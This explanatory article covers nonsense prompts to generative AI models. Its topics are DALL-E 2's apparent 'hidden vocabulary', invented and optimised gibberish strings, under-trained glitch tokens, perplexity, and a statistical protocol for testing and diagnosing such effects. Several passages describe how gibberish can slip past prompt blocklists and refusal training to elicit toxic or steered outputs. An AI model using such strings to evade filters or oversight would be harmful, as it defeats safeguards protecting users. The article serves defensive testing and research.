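# Security risks of nonsense inputs to generative AI models

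## What nonsense prompts and content filters are

A nonsense prompt, or gibberish input, is an input to a generative AI model that has no apparent meaning to a human reader. Some of these inputs still consistently make a model produce the same kind of output. In a well-known case, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds. They checked whether such strings were misspelt words from another language and found no match.

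Nonsense prompts matter for security because they might get past an image generator's filters. OpenAI stated on its page *DALL·E 2* that it would not generate an image if its filters flagged the text of a prompt. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported better text filters in the same month that the nonsense string for birds became public. A filter that looks for known words has nothing to flag in a string without any. If gibberish can stand for something as harmless as birds, it might also stand for something the filter is meant to block, a worry that Daras and Dimakis raised. They added that wildly unpredictable behaviour is a concern even when it is rare. Rare failures add up at today's volumes. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week, so a fault in one image per million would mean 4,000 faulty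 images a week.

### The path of a prompt through a deployed system

An image service's prompt filter checks the user's text before it reaches the generator. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which rejects prompts that contain listed words. The bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", passes because no blocklist contains it. Other prompt filters use a classifier (a model that sorts texts into permitted and forbidden ones) or send the prompt to a large language model together with the service's rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists prompt classifiers and refusals by ChatGPT among the safeguards for that later generator.

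Next comes the tokeniser, which splits the text into tokens, the units that the model works with. A token is often a fragment of a word. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding: as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, explain, the procedure starts from the smallest units and keeps merging neighbouring pairs, following an ordered list of rules learned from a body of text, until no rule applies. Take the invented word "mipplo" and a toy tokeniser with three rules:

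1. join p and l
2. join m and i
3. join pl and o

The letters m-i-p-p-l-o become m-i-p-pl-o, then mi-p-pl-o, and finally the three tokens "mi", "p" and "plo". The same rules produce the token "plo" from the real bird name "plover", so a made-up word can share a token with a familiar one. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suspected that something like this explained the bird string, which shares tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

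The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In an image generator, a text encoder turns these embeddings into further numbers that guide the image. DALL-E 2 used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space of numbers. From this point on, the prompt's spelling affects the output only through these numbers.

A text model has no separate encoder of this sort. The language model itself uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, changes these probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. This training isn't a filter, and it depends on the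 model treating the request as harmful.

The output filter comes last and checks what the model has produced before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for an image generator released in September 2026, describes this check and the ones before it. A language model first checks the request against policy before it reaches the image system. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all text and images that go into the generator, and later the finished picture. With the bird string, the output filter would see a picture of a bird and let it through. If the string had produced a forbidden picture, the filter could still have stopped it, because it checks the picture itself, however the prompt was written.

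### Four kinds of nonsense input

Random characters, such as "xq7 vlpz#t", are gibberish to everybody. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) note in *Talking Nonsense* that chat models typically replied to a completely random string of tokens by saying, in effect, that the question made no sense. The general form of the reply is therefore predictable, but nobody can use such a string to control its content.

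Invented words that resemble real ones can do much more. Millière's "uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds from it. A looser resemblance can also work, as when "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village. Most people would call the first word gibberish and take the second for a place they had never heard of, though Millière concedes that a reader who knew enough languages could work out the first as well. Such words have fairly predictable effects on the model they were tested on, but may not have the same effects on another. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which has a similar name but a different design. The bird string that Daras and Dimakis found fits best in this group because it looks like Latin, although nobody composed it and they copied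 it from garbled lettering in a picture DALL-E 2 had made.

An optimised string is a token sequence that an automated search has found for its effect on a model. It tends to look like gibberish to a person, with stray brackets, scraps of code, word fragments from several languages and the odd readable word. One harmless example from Cherepanova and Zou begins ":::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in" and led a Llama 2 chat model to answer that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis. The effect is predictable because the search selected for it. In their tests, the search found a working string for 40% of the target sentences from Wikipedia on the smaller Llama 2 model and for 66% on Vicuna-7B, another open model of that period.

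But the effect depends on the exact string. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token, more than 70% of the successful prompts failed. Some nonsense strings may be more robust. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes noisy-looking strings that work across several models and tasks, though this is partly because its search favoured strings that several models could translate back into plain language.

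Strings with under-trained tokens can look ordinary. An under-trained token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller body of text, so a string that is common there can get its own token even if it is rare in the text used to train the model. Usernames such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" are typical examples. That string has its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Land and Bartolo found it under-trained in two later models with the same vocabulary. They tested suspect tokens with prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as confirmed if the probability of repeating it stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a model's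 vocabulary.

Tang and colleagues report much larger shares, about 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Qwen3.8-27B, but the two sets of figures shouldn't be read as a trend. They define a "glitch token" as one that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. Models also miscount the letters of ordinary words, so this definition includes many well-trained tokens. In their example, a model asked about "fort awesome" described a library of icons; asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. "Fortawesome" doesn't look like gibberish. It is often possible to predict that a model will mishandle such a token, but seldom what it will produce instead. Citing reports by others, Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, both 2026 models.

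The groups overlap. A search for optimised strings can pick under-trained tokens, for instance, and a random string can contain one by accident.

### Perplexity

A person sees at a glance that a line of brackets and word stumps is odd. A program needs a number for this, and a common choice is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. It is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token:

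perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, and the mean is −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 would give a perplexity of 1,000.

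Cherepanova and Zou measured perplexity for Llama 2 and reported it as logarithms. Converted with the formula above, their natural prompts had a typical perplexity of about 60, while the optimised strings and strings of random tokens were both above 100,000. In this sample, perplexity separates gibberish from ordinary prose very well, but it doesn't distinguish optimised strings from harmless noise. It also depends on the language model that computes it, so text in a language that the model handles poorly can score high without being nonsense.

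### Triggers, backdoors and adversarial examples

People discussing nonsense prompts often confuse triggers, implanted backdoors and natural backdoors. A trigger is an input string that reliably sets off a particular behaviour, however the connection came about. An implanted backdoor is a trigger and response that someone deliberately put into a model during training, for example by adding a few thousand pictures of one product with the same made-up word in every caption. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone implanted a backdoor. Daras and Dimakis found their bird string in a finished model and gave no evidence that anyone had planted it. Some researchers call such cases "natural backdoors", a proposed term.

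An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model err where a person would not. The idea comes from image recognition, where, as Millière recounts, a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a classifier badly misjudge it for no reason that people can see. The same method doesn't quite work for text, because text consists of separate characters and changes to them are usually visible. Millière therefore counts nonsense prompts as adversarial examples in a broader sense, because they look meaningless and innocent to people but produce specific content. In this sense, every optimised string is an adversarial example, but "fortawesome" in an honest question about software is not, because nobody crafted it to cause an error.

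### Three kinds of harm

Most people first think of prohibited output, where a nonsense string passes the prompt filter or gets around the model's training to refuse. Older tests by Cherepanova and Zou suggest that this can happen. On the smaller Llama 2 model, their search for nonsense prompts succeeded for 55% of toxic target sentences and 40% of sentences from Wikipedia, even though the model's developers had trained it to avoid toxic content. Cherepanova and Zou took this as a sign that alignment training did not extend to gibberish. However, the difference may partly reflect the fact that the toxic sentences already had a high probability under the models, since the search generally succeeded more often for such sets of sentences. The tests also measured the model alone, with no filter on its input or output.

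Hidden steering of an ordinary task is harder to notice because the output breaks no rule, even though something irrelevant in the input has biased it. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that have nothing to do with the task but still change the answers. Given a readable instruction of this kind, the open model Qwen3.5-27B picked option A on 99.7% of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. When told directly to pick the first answer, it did so on 92.2%.

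Batorski and colleagues also tried true nonsense prompts, made mostly of meaningless tokens with just enough English to specify the answer format. The share of option A fell to 57%. They conclude that gibberish does as well as readable text at raising accuracy or producing wrong answers, but on each goal it did better in two of the four models and worse in the other two. A wrong-answer rate of about 80% is also close to the 75% that blind guessing among four options would give. This steering seems to need some readable text, at least in the models they tested, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

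The remaining harm can occur without an attacker. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens can turn up by accident and break an application, and that this risk is greater now that models retrieve and process outside data on their own. Tang and colleagues say the tokens are likely to appear in product names, database fields and identifiers in program code. For example, a customer might ask a support assistant about "fortawesome" and get an answer about a fort-building game. Neither filter would stop this, because the question is innocent and the answer breaks no policy.

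## Testing whether a nonsense prompt has a consistent effect

Before trying to explain or block a nonsense prompt, a defender needs to know how often it produces the reported output and how often other gibberish does the same. One picture isn't enough to show a consistent effect. DALL-E 2 started each picture from random noise, so the same prompt gave different pictures, and occasionally one would contain the reported subject, such as a bird, whatever the prompt was. The 2022 argument over DALL-E 2's supposed language illustrates the need for these counts, because the published evidence contained very few of them.

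### The original experiment

Daras and Dimakis could send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the pictures, but they couldn't inspect the model. DALL-E 2 was known to be bad at drawing text, so a prompt that called for writing usually gave a picture with garbled lettering. They used prompts such as "The word vegetables written in 10 languages" to get such a picture, read the lettering by eye and typed it out. Then they sent the typed text back as a new prompt and looked at what DALL-E 2 drew.

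The researchers' best-known strings came from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." The resulting picture included the word "Vicootes", which produced images of vegetable dishes when they used it as a prompt. The picture also contained the bird string, and they suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. Repeating the farmers prompt produced "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to stand for bugs or pests. A prompt for two whales talking about food produced the text "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced images of seafood when used as a prompt.

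The bird string was much more robust than the bug string, which produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and other things, mostly animals, in the rest. The bird string still worked inside a longer prompt, such as one for an image of a cartoon "apoploe vesrreaitais", although in some styles it produced flying insects instead of birds. Daras and Dimakis also joined the two strings with an English verb, as "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and got birds eating bugs in some of the images.

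They admitted that robust strings were hard to find. Some of the text DALL-E 2 wrote produced random images when they used it as a prompt. To find better strings, they had to try several ways of getting DALL-E 2 to write text, pick out parts of it and test each one. They don't report how many strings they tried or how many images "about half" is based on. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bird string's success also came from an unspecified number of attempts.

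The method left a lot of room for interpretation. Daras and Dimakis had to decide which letters the distorted shapes were, and their readings vary. The whale string is "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" in the paper, with a note that the text was at least close to that, but "Wa ch zod rea" on Daras's own page about the work. That page also gives the bird string with two different endings. The two also had to decide what counted as a success. A caption about vegetables that leads to birds isn't obviously one, and it counted only because they explained it as birds in the vegetable patch. A similar story would have worked for rabbits, rain or a tractor. When insects turned up under the bird string, they widened its meaning to "something that flies".

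### The objections

Daras announced the result on Twitter on 31 May 2022, writing "DALLE-2 has a secret language." Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* quotes a reply from Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, who said the claims were astounding perhaps because, "for the most part, they're not true". Hilton had tried the bug string with other words around it, and when he added "3D render", he got undersea creatures and rocks. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes his conclusion: "My best guess? It's random chance." He said the results looked more like "stochastic, random noise" than a language, though he allowed that the bird string might look like the scientific name of some bird or bug.

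Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator, was less critical of the paper. According to Analytics India Magazine, she called it a helpful illustration of how easily people see things in a "language-y" way, and a good example of how weird big models can get. Her point is more about the observers than the model. People who expect a word to have a meaning will find one in a set of pictures, especially if they know what the word is supposed to mean.

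On the day Daras posted the original claim, Joscha Bach wrote in a thread that the bird effect was "not a hoax" but that its connection to the text in DALL-E 2's pictures was "spurious" (Bach, 2022). Daras's thread had treated the two as linked. In Bach's account, the model pieced letters together badly and produced different "secret words" every time. These were random strings, but a random string can still point to a consistent region in the model's embedding space. If Bach was right, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" did produce birds, but its appearance in the picture of farmers was unrelated to that effect.

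His distinction matters for testing because each claim needs its own experiment. To test the claim that garbled text reflects the caption behind it, someone could collect one string from each of ten captions on different subjects and generate a set of pictures from each string. A rater who doesn't know the strings' sources would then match each set to a caption, using every caption once. Guessing gives one correct match on average, and four or more only about 1.9% of the time. The test would have to exclude ordinary misspellings, because they may still contain parts of the requested word. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* mentions a sign that should have read "Deep Learning" but came out as "Deinp Lerpt".

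Few people could check either claim because DALL-E 2 was in a closed test, to which OpenAI planned to add 1,000 users a week. Aaron Snoswell, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, warned in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* that the publicly shared images had been picked from among many outputs and should be taken with "a fairly large grain of salt". He also noted that DALL-E 2 produced an image for every prompt, so a sharp, coherent picture was no evidence that the prompt had a meaning in the model. The strings also didn't necessarily combine into coherent scenes, the way words in a real language would.

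Others accepted the effect and tried to explain it by how DALL-E 2 split words into tokens. ScienceAlert (2022) reproduces a post by Rapha Gontijo Lopes of Google Brain, who combined pieces of the scientific names of two groups of fish into "placoactin knunfidg". He reported that DALL-E 2 consistently drew fish for this prompt, but he gave no counts either.

"Random chance" can mean two things here. The first few samples may have happened to show birds, in which case fresh samples would show something else. Or the string may have ended up near birds in the embedding space by accident, and fresh samples would still show birds. Hilton seems to have meant mostly the first, and Bach described the second. The second is as serious for security as a real vocabulary would be, since anyone can use a string that works every time.

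By this standard, the bird string was probably real. Bach accepted it, and Vice wrote that it always produced birds, which is slightly more than the authors claimed. Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *Moving to Substack, Scaling Up, Image Generation* later concluded that it gave mostly bird-related images, while most of the other terms were "just noise". The evidence for the other strings is much weaker. For "Vicootes" and the whale string, it consists of a few pictures with no stated success rate, and Hilton's test suggests that the bug string's effect depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

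### What the authors conceded

The paper makes more cautious claims than the Twitter thread. Its title refers to a "hidden vocabulary" rather than a "secret language", and a vocabulary doesn't need a grammar. The thread says the bug string "means bugs or pests", and the paper adds the qualifier "(sometimes)". Daras and Dimakis call their study of the vocabulary very preliminary, discuss its limitations, and thank Tatman and others on Twitter for constructive feedback.

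They kept their main claim. They answered the objection that most strings fail by saying that even a few working ones would be a security problem. That is a fair reply to Ruder, who was judging whether DALL-E 2 had a language, but it doesn't address whether the successes were due to chance. A search through enough strings will turn up a few apparent successes even if none of the strings has any effect. Only counts and controls could settle the question. The version presented at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop kept the new title and the same examples in its abstract.

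### Later tests

A post on the website of the database company Weaviate describes an informal test of a nonsense prompt on DALL-E 3, soon after the model's release. Its author asked for a conversation between two farmers about fantasy creatures, took the string "cagama gur gerano" from the resulting image, and reported that prompting the model with it produced a fantasy creature. But the string sounds like a name from a fantasy novel, and DALL-E 3 might have drawn a fantasy creature for any string that sounds like such a name. The post describes no other strings for comparison.

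Nobody can now test whether the bird string has a consistent effect by querying DALL-E 2 through OpenAI. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API, the interface through which other programs send prompts, on 12 May 2026. OpenAI explains in its documentation that the standard API no longer accepts requests for a model once it has been shut down. The bird string is therefore a historical case, and a defender has to test the model in use.

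### Setting up a test

The tester first writes down the exact string, including capitals, spaces and punctuation, because optimised strings often stop working when a single token changes. Nobody can now say which ending of the bird string was tested in which picture. Before seeing any new output, the tester also writes down what will count as a hit. "Shows at least one insect, spider or similar small invertebrate" is specific enough, but "something to do with farms" is too vague.

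The tester next generates new images. The ones that first drew attention to the string can't count, because they are the reason it was chosen for testing. The tester decides on a number in advance, say 20, and keeps every image generated. Each needs a new random seed, the number from which a generator derives its starting noise. A text model with its temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks the next token) at zero gives more or less the same reply each time, so 20 replies count as a single observation. It also helps to log the model version, the date and any refusals. If the service rewrites prompts before they reach the generator, the log should include the rewritten text, since the effect may come from the rewriting.

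Then the tester needs controls, which are nonsense strings for which nobody has claimed an effect. They should resemble the suspect string as closely as possible in length, number of words and tokens, and appearance. A row of random consonants is a poor control for a Latin-looking string. It might give abstract patterns, while any Latin-looking string might give an animal or a plant because captions with Latin names usually describe one. This concern is plausible because the other images from the bug string were mostly animals. Good controls for the strings of Daras and Dimakis would have been randomly chosen pieces of garbled lettering, read from other pictures in the same way. The test should also include a few prompts in plain English, such as "a beetle". If the raters don't find bugs in those pictures, something is wrong with the rating.

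The raters must not know which string produced which picture. Someone else removes the prompts, mixes the suspect, control and plain-English pictures in random order and hands them over with the written definition. This takes care of Tatman's point about people seeing language everywhere. Two raters are better than one, but their raw agreement can mislead when hits are rare. Suppose each of them marks 10% of the pictures as bugs. If they marked pictures at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

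kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters with a kappa that low need a clearer definition of a bug.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose bugs appear in 5% of the control pictures, and the tester generates 20 pictures from a suspect string. If the string has no special effect, the probability of k or more pictures with bugs is

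P(k or more) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(20−i), for i from k to 20

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 20. One picture with bugs is what to expect on average. Four or more occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, which looks like good evidence if the tester had only one string in mind from the start.

Such a result is much weaker evidence when it comes from a search. Someone who screens 1,000 strings that have no consistent effect in this way will find about 16 that reach four or more, and could post any of them on Twitter as an apparent success. The table gives the figures for stricter thresholds.

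| Pictures with bugs, out of 20 | Probability by chance for one string | Expected false discoveries in 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1 in 63 | 16 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 390 | 2.6 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 29,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 88 million | 0.00001 |

The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to account for testing many strings. It divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of strings tested. For a 5% risk of any false discovery among 1,000 strings, each string has to pass at 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Ten pictures out of 20 pass this threshold easily, and seven out of 20 barely pass.

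Nobody can tell whether Daras and Dimakis's bug string passed, because "about half" could mean 10 images out of 20 or 2 out of 4, which are very different results. At the same 5% rate, two or more out of four would happen by chance 1.4% of the time, so a search through 1,000 strings would turn up about 14 such cases. The true rate for Latin-looking gibberish in DALL-E 2 is also unknown and may well have been above 5%.

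Measuring the control rate requires as much care as testing the suspect string. If the 5% comes from 5 bugs in 100 control pictures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. At that rate, four or more bugs in 20 pictures would occur by chance 17% of the time, and a threshold of seven or more would give about 4 false discoveries in 1,000 strings. Ten or more would still pass the correction. A loose definition of a hit produces even more false discoveries. If "something that flies" appears in 30% of control pictures, ten or more hits in 20 would occur by chance almost 5% of the time, or for about 48 strings in a search of 1,000.

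Always requiring ten hits out of 20 would miss many real effects, because a string that produces bugs half the time reaches that threshold in only 59% of tests. It's better to test in two rounds. The first round keeps every string with four or more hits, which includes 99.9% of the strings that work half the time and about 16 of the useless ones. The second round generates 20 new pictures from each remaining string, and the correction only has to cover those strings. With 17 of them, requiring five or more hits keeps the risk of any false discovery in the second round below 5% and catches about 99% of the strings that work half the time. This adds 340 pictures to the first 20,000.

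The average for the controls doesn't show whether the strings differ from one another. A rate of 5% can mean that every control string gives a bug in one picture out of 20, or that one control string in 20 always gives bugs and the others never do. In the second case, the formula above doesn't apply because the strings differ, and the bug-producing control is itself a nonsense prompt with a consistent effect, of the kind Bach described. The tester should therefore use many control strings with several pictures each, look at the results for each string, and put any control that stands out through a second round as well.

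### Other wordings and later models

A string that passes the test alone may fail when other words are added, as Hilton's "3D render" showed. The tester can choose a few wordings in advance, such as the string alone, "a photo of" the string and "a 3D render of" it, and generate the same number of pictures for each. The controls must be tested in the same wordings, since the added words themselves change what the model draws. The tester should keep the results for each wording separate, because an average of 50% could hide a string that works every time in one wording and never in another.

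If adding "3D render" to a prompt makes a string produce undersea creatures instead of bugs, that is strong evidence against the claim that the string means "bugs" to the model. But it should not reassure a defender much, because an attacker doesn't need the string to work in every prompt and will use a wording in which it does.

Prompts that combine nonsense strings need an additional control. In the prompt for birds eating bugs, the bird string and the English word "eating" may have been enough to produce the scene, because birds in pictures often eat insects. Replacing the bug string with a control string, and changing nothing else, tests this. If 12 of 20 pictures show birds eating bugs with the original string and 11 of 20 do with the control, there is no sign that the bug string contributed anything. Replacing only the bird string tests its contribution in the same way.

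A result also holds only for the model that produced it. The made-up word that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, and providers now replace their models quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* for the DALL-E models recommended two successors, including gpt-image-1-mini. On 2 June 2026, three weeks after DALL-E 2 went offline, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page announced the removal of older GPT Image models, and gpt-image-1-mini is due to be removed on 1 December. A defender should keep the strings, controls, settings and definitions from each test and rerun the whole set whenever the model or its text encoder changes. The rerun should include the strings that failed, because a string that had no effect on the old model may affect the new one.

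## Finding out why a nonsense prompt works

Once tests show that a string has a consistent effect, a defender needs to know why it works, because the right repair depends on the cause. If the cause is one badly trained token, splitting that token differently may be enough. If the string works because it contains pieces of real bird names, blocking it achieves little, since anyone can build another word from the same pieces.

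Each explanation below is a hypothesis that predicts what will happen when a tester changes part of the string. The changed strings need the same controlled test as the original. More than one explanation can be true of the same string.

### Shared word fragments

Millière suggested that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may have produced birds because it shares tokens with the names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae, but didn't test this on the string itself. Both resemblances are in the first word, so if the hypothesis is right, "Apoploe" alone should produce birds and "vesrreaitais" alone shouldn't. If the second word also produces birds, the shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. The letters "apo" also begin words like "apothecary", so they probably wouldn't be enough without "plo".

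Millière instead invented words and looked at what DALL-E 2 drew. He called his main method macaronic prompting, after an old term for text that mixes languages. It joins pieces of words for the same thing in several languages, as in "uccoisegeljaros" for birds. "Insekafetti" produced images of bugs, and "coniglapkaninc" produced images of rabbits. He also tried an abstract idea, with a prompt for a man in a state of "exaspenttausacion".

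These examples support the idea that a fragment can bring its associations into a new word. They also suggest that the new word need not contain exactly the same tokens as the real one. Millière made some words, such as "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", by cutting real words without regard to the tokeniser's boundaries, and reported that they worked just as well. Perhaps the text encoder had learned to cope with odd spellings, which are common in internet captions.

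His other method, which he called evocative prompting, uses invented words that contain no meaningful pieces of real words and rely on their overall look. "Vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen" look like names of medicines, and "Valtorigiano" produced images of an old Italian town. Pseudo-Latin names produced images of living things. He could narrow these down by adding English fragments, so that "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals and "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects.

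The bird string could belong to either class, because it contains the fragments "apo" and "plo" and also looks like the Latin name of a species. If only the overall look matters, other Latin-looking strings should produce pictures of all kinds of animals and plants, with an occasional bird. If the fragments matter, birds should be much more common when the string contains them. A tester could generate pictures from 20 Latin-looking names that contain both fragments and 20 that contain neither, then compare the share of birds.

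Moving the same words to another model changes the tokeniser, the training data and the design all at once. Some of Millière's words, including "maripofarterling" for butterflies, worked in both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini. Others failed, such as the butterfly word that turned into mushrooms. The bird hybrid "voiscellpajaraux" and a similar hybrid for lizards both gave houses in DALL-E mini. Millière suggested that the houses might be a success of the other kind, since the words look French and so did the architecture. That may be right, but if both birds and houses count as successes, the hypothesis is very hard to refute, so the tester has to write down beforehand which of the two it predicts.

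Millière also suspected that larger models are more vulnerable, because he saw words that worked only in DALL-E 2 and none that worked only in DALL-E mini. If he composed the words on DALL-E 2 and kept those that worked, he would have seen this pattern even if larger models were no more vulnerable. He presents sample pictures, some of which he describes as not cherry-picked, but gives no success rates. The study therefore shows that such words can work, but defenders can't use it to estimate how often they do, especially on a model from 2026.

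### Closeness in the encoder

It helps to picture the numbers from a text encoder as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a toy encoder gives (1, 2, 2) for "bird", (2, 1, 2) for a nonsense string and (2, −2, 1) for "teapot". Each arrow has a length of 3. A similarity of 1 means two arrows point in the same direction. The similarity of "bird" and the nonsense string is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89, and that of "bird" and "teapot" is (2 − 4 + 2) / 9, or 0.

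The embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may lie near that of "bird", which would give the image generator roughly the same guidance from both. This conjecture is a precise version of Joscha Bach's account of the string. It is plausible, but the 2022 studies don't establish it, since neither Daras and Dimakis nor Millière published any embedding measurements.

Anyone with access to a generator's text encoder can test the conjecture on that model, but a single similarity value is weak evidence. A similarity of 0.75 between a suspect string and "bird" is uninformative if the string's similarity to "teapot" is 0.76, or if most control strings are just as close to "bird". In some encoders, all embeddings point partly in the same direction, which makes every pair look similar.

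The tester should therefore compare ranks. One way is to rank 1,000 common nouns by their similarity to the suspect string and see where "bird" falls. If it is in the top ten, and it ranks that high for hardly any control string, the result supports the conjecture. If "bird" ranks 400th and the string still reliably produces birds, closeness by this measure isn't the explanation. The tester must choose "bird" from the pictures before ranking the nouns, not from the top of the list afterward, because some noun will always come first.

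Batorski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a description of the task and each of their irrelevant but readable prompts. They did the same for prompts about unrelated things, such as restoring the lens of an abandoned lighthouse. The irrelevant prompts that raised accuracy were about as far from the task as the unrelated ones, while ordinary task instructions were much closer. This is evidence that the irrelevant prompts don't work by describing the task in a disguised form. But a prompt can steer a model to option A just by resembling the idea of "first", and they didn't measure similarity to that idea.

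A high rank for "bird" doesn't explain why the string's embedding is close to that word. The cause may be shared fragments, in which case both explanations are correct and describe different stages of the same process. To check whether closeness is related to the pictures, the tester can make 30 variants of the string, each with a small change, and see whether the variants closer to "bird" also produce more birds. If they don't, the generator is probably using information not reflected in the single similarity score. Many image generators take in a separate list of numbers for each token of the prompt, and a summary of the whole prompt can hide what one token contributes.

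### Under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens arise when the tokeniser's data and the model's training text don't match. Land and Bartolo traced the origin of some of these tokens in StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the tokeniser's data. Several came from one document that repeated a long dummy word to show how long variable names in Java can be. Another, "Ostschwizertütsch", came from a file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

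The merging procedure also leaves rarely used intermediate tokens in the vocabulary. To build a token for the username "TheNitromeFan", GPT-2's tokeniser first needs one for "TheNitrome". The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but the tokeniser uses the longer one whenever the full username appears in a text, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's input.

A comparison of open models supports this account. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B were trained on the same collection of text as their tokeniser, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only about 1% of the suspect tokens as under-trained. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and they confirmed about 18%. The models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch between OLMo's training text and its tokeniser's is the obvious explanation for such a large gap.

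A token's embedding can show that the token was under-trained. Training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the text. Otherwise, in many models, only weight decay affects it, which pulls the model's numbers slightly towards zero at every step. The embedding of an unused token therefore tends to be unusually short. For models that use the same table of embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo measured each token's cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. These indicators greatly reduce the number of tokens that need testing. In OLMo, testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, while testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li et al. (2024) analysed 7,895 faulty tokens from ten models and then searched for such tokens by looking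 for clusters in the embeddings.

A defender who can't inspect the weights can ask the model to repeat the suspect string exactly. A single failure isn't conclusive, because a model may also fail by translating a foreign word or dropping a leading space. Testing the string with and without a leading space helps, since the space can change the tokens. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's tokens for strings such as "$PostalCodesNL" were very sensitive to a leading space.

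With an open model, a more direct test is to keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. The same word can usually be split in several ways, and if the fault disappears with a different split, the original token was probably the cause. Tang and colleagues applied this idea to whole vocabularies. They first deleted the merge rules that produce faulty tokens. On Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, because the tokeniser builds some normal tokens from faulty ones. For instance, "rastructure" is needed to assemble "Infrastructure". Since there are many more normal tokens, the model ended up with more faulty tokens than before.

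Their repair, GlitchPatch, tests alternative splits for each faulty token in advance and stores the best one. It then substitutes that split wherever the token appears in a prompt, without changing the rules. GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and an average of 85% across ten models. It can't break normal tokens because it never replaces them.

The repair may be weaker evidence of under-training than it seems, because Tang and colleagues also count mistakes in spelling and in counting characters as faults, and smaller pieces make both tasks easier even when the original token is well trained. Two of their results weaken this objection. The average was still 82% when they counted only failures to repeat. And splitting faulty tokens into single characters, which ought to make spelling easiest, fixed only about half of them in the three models they tried.

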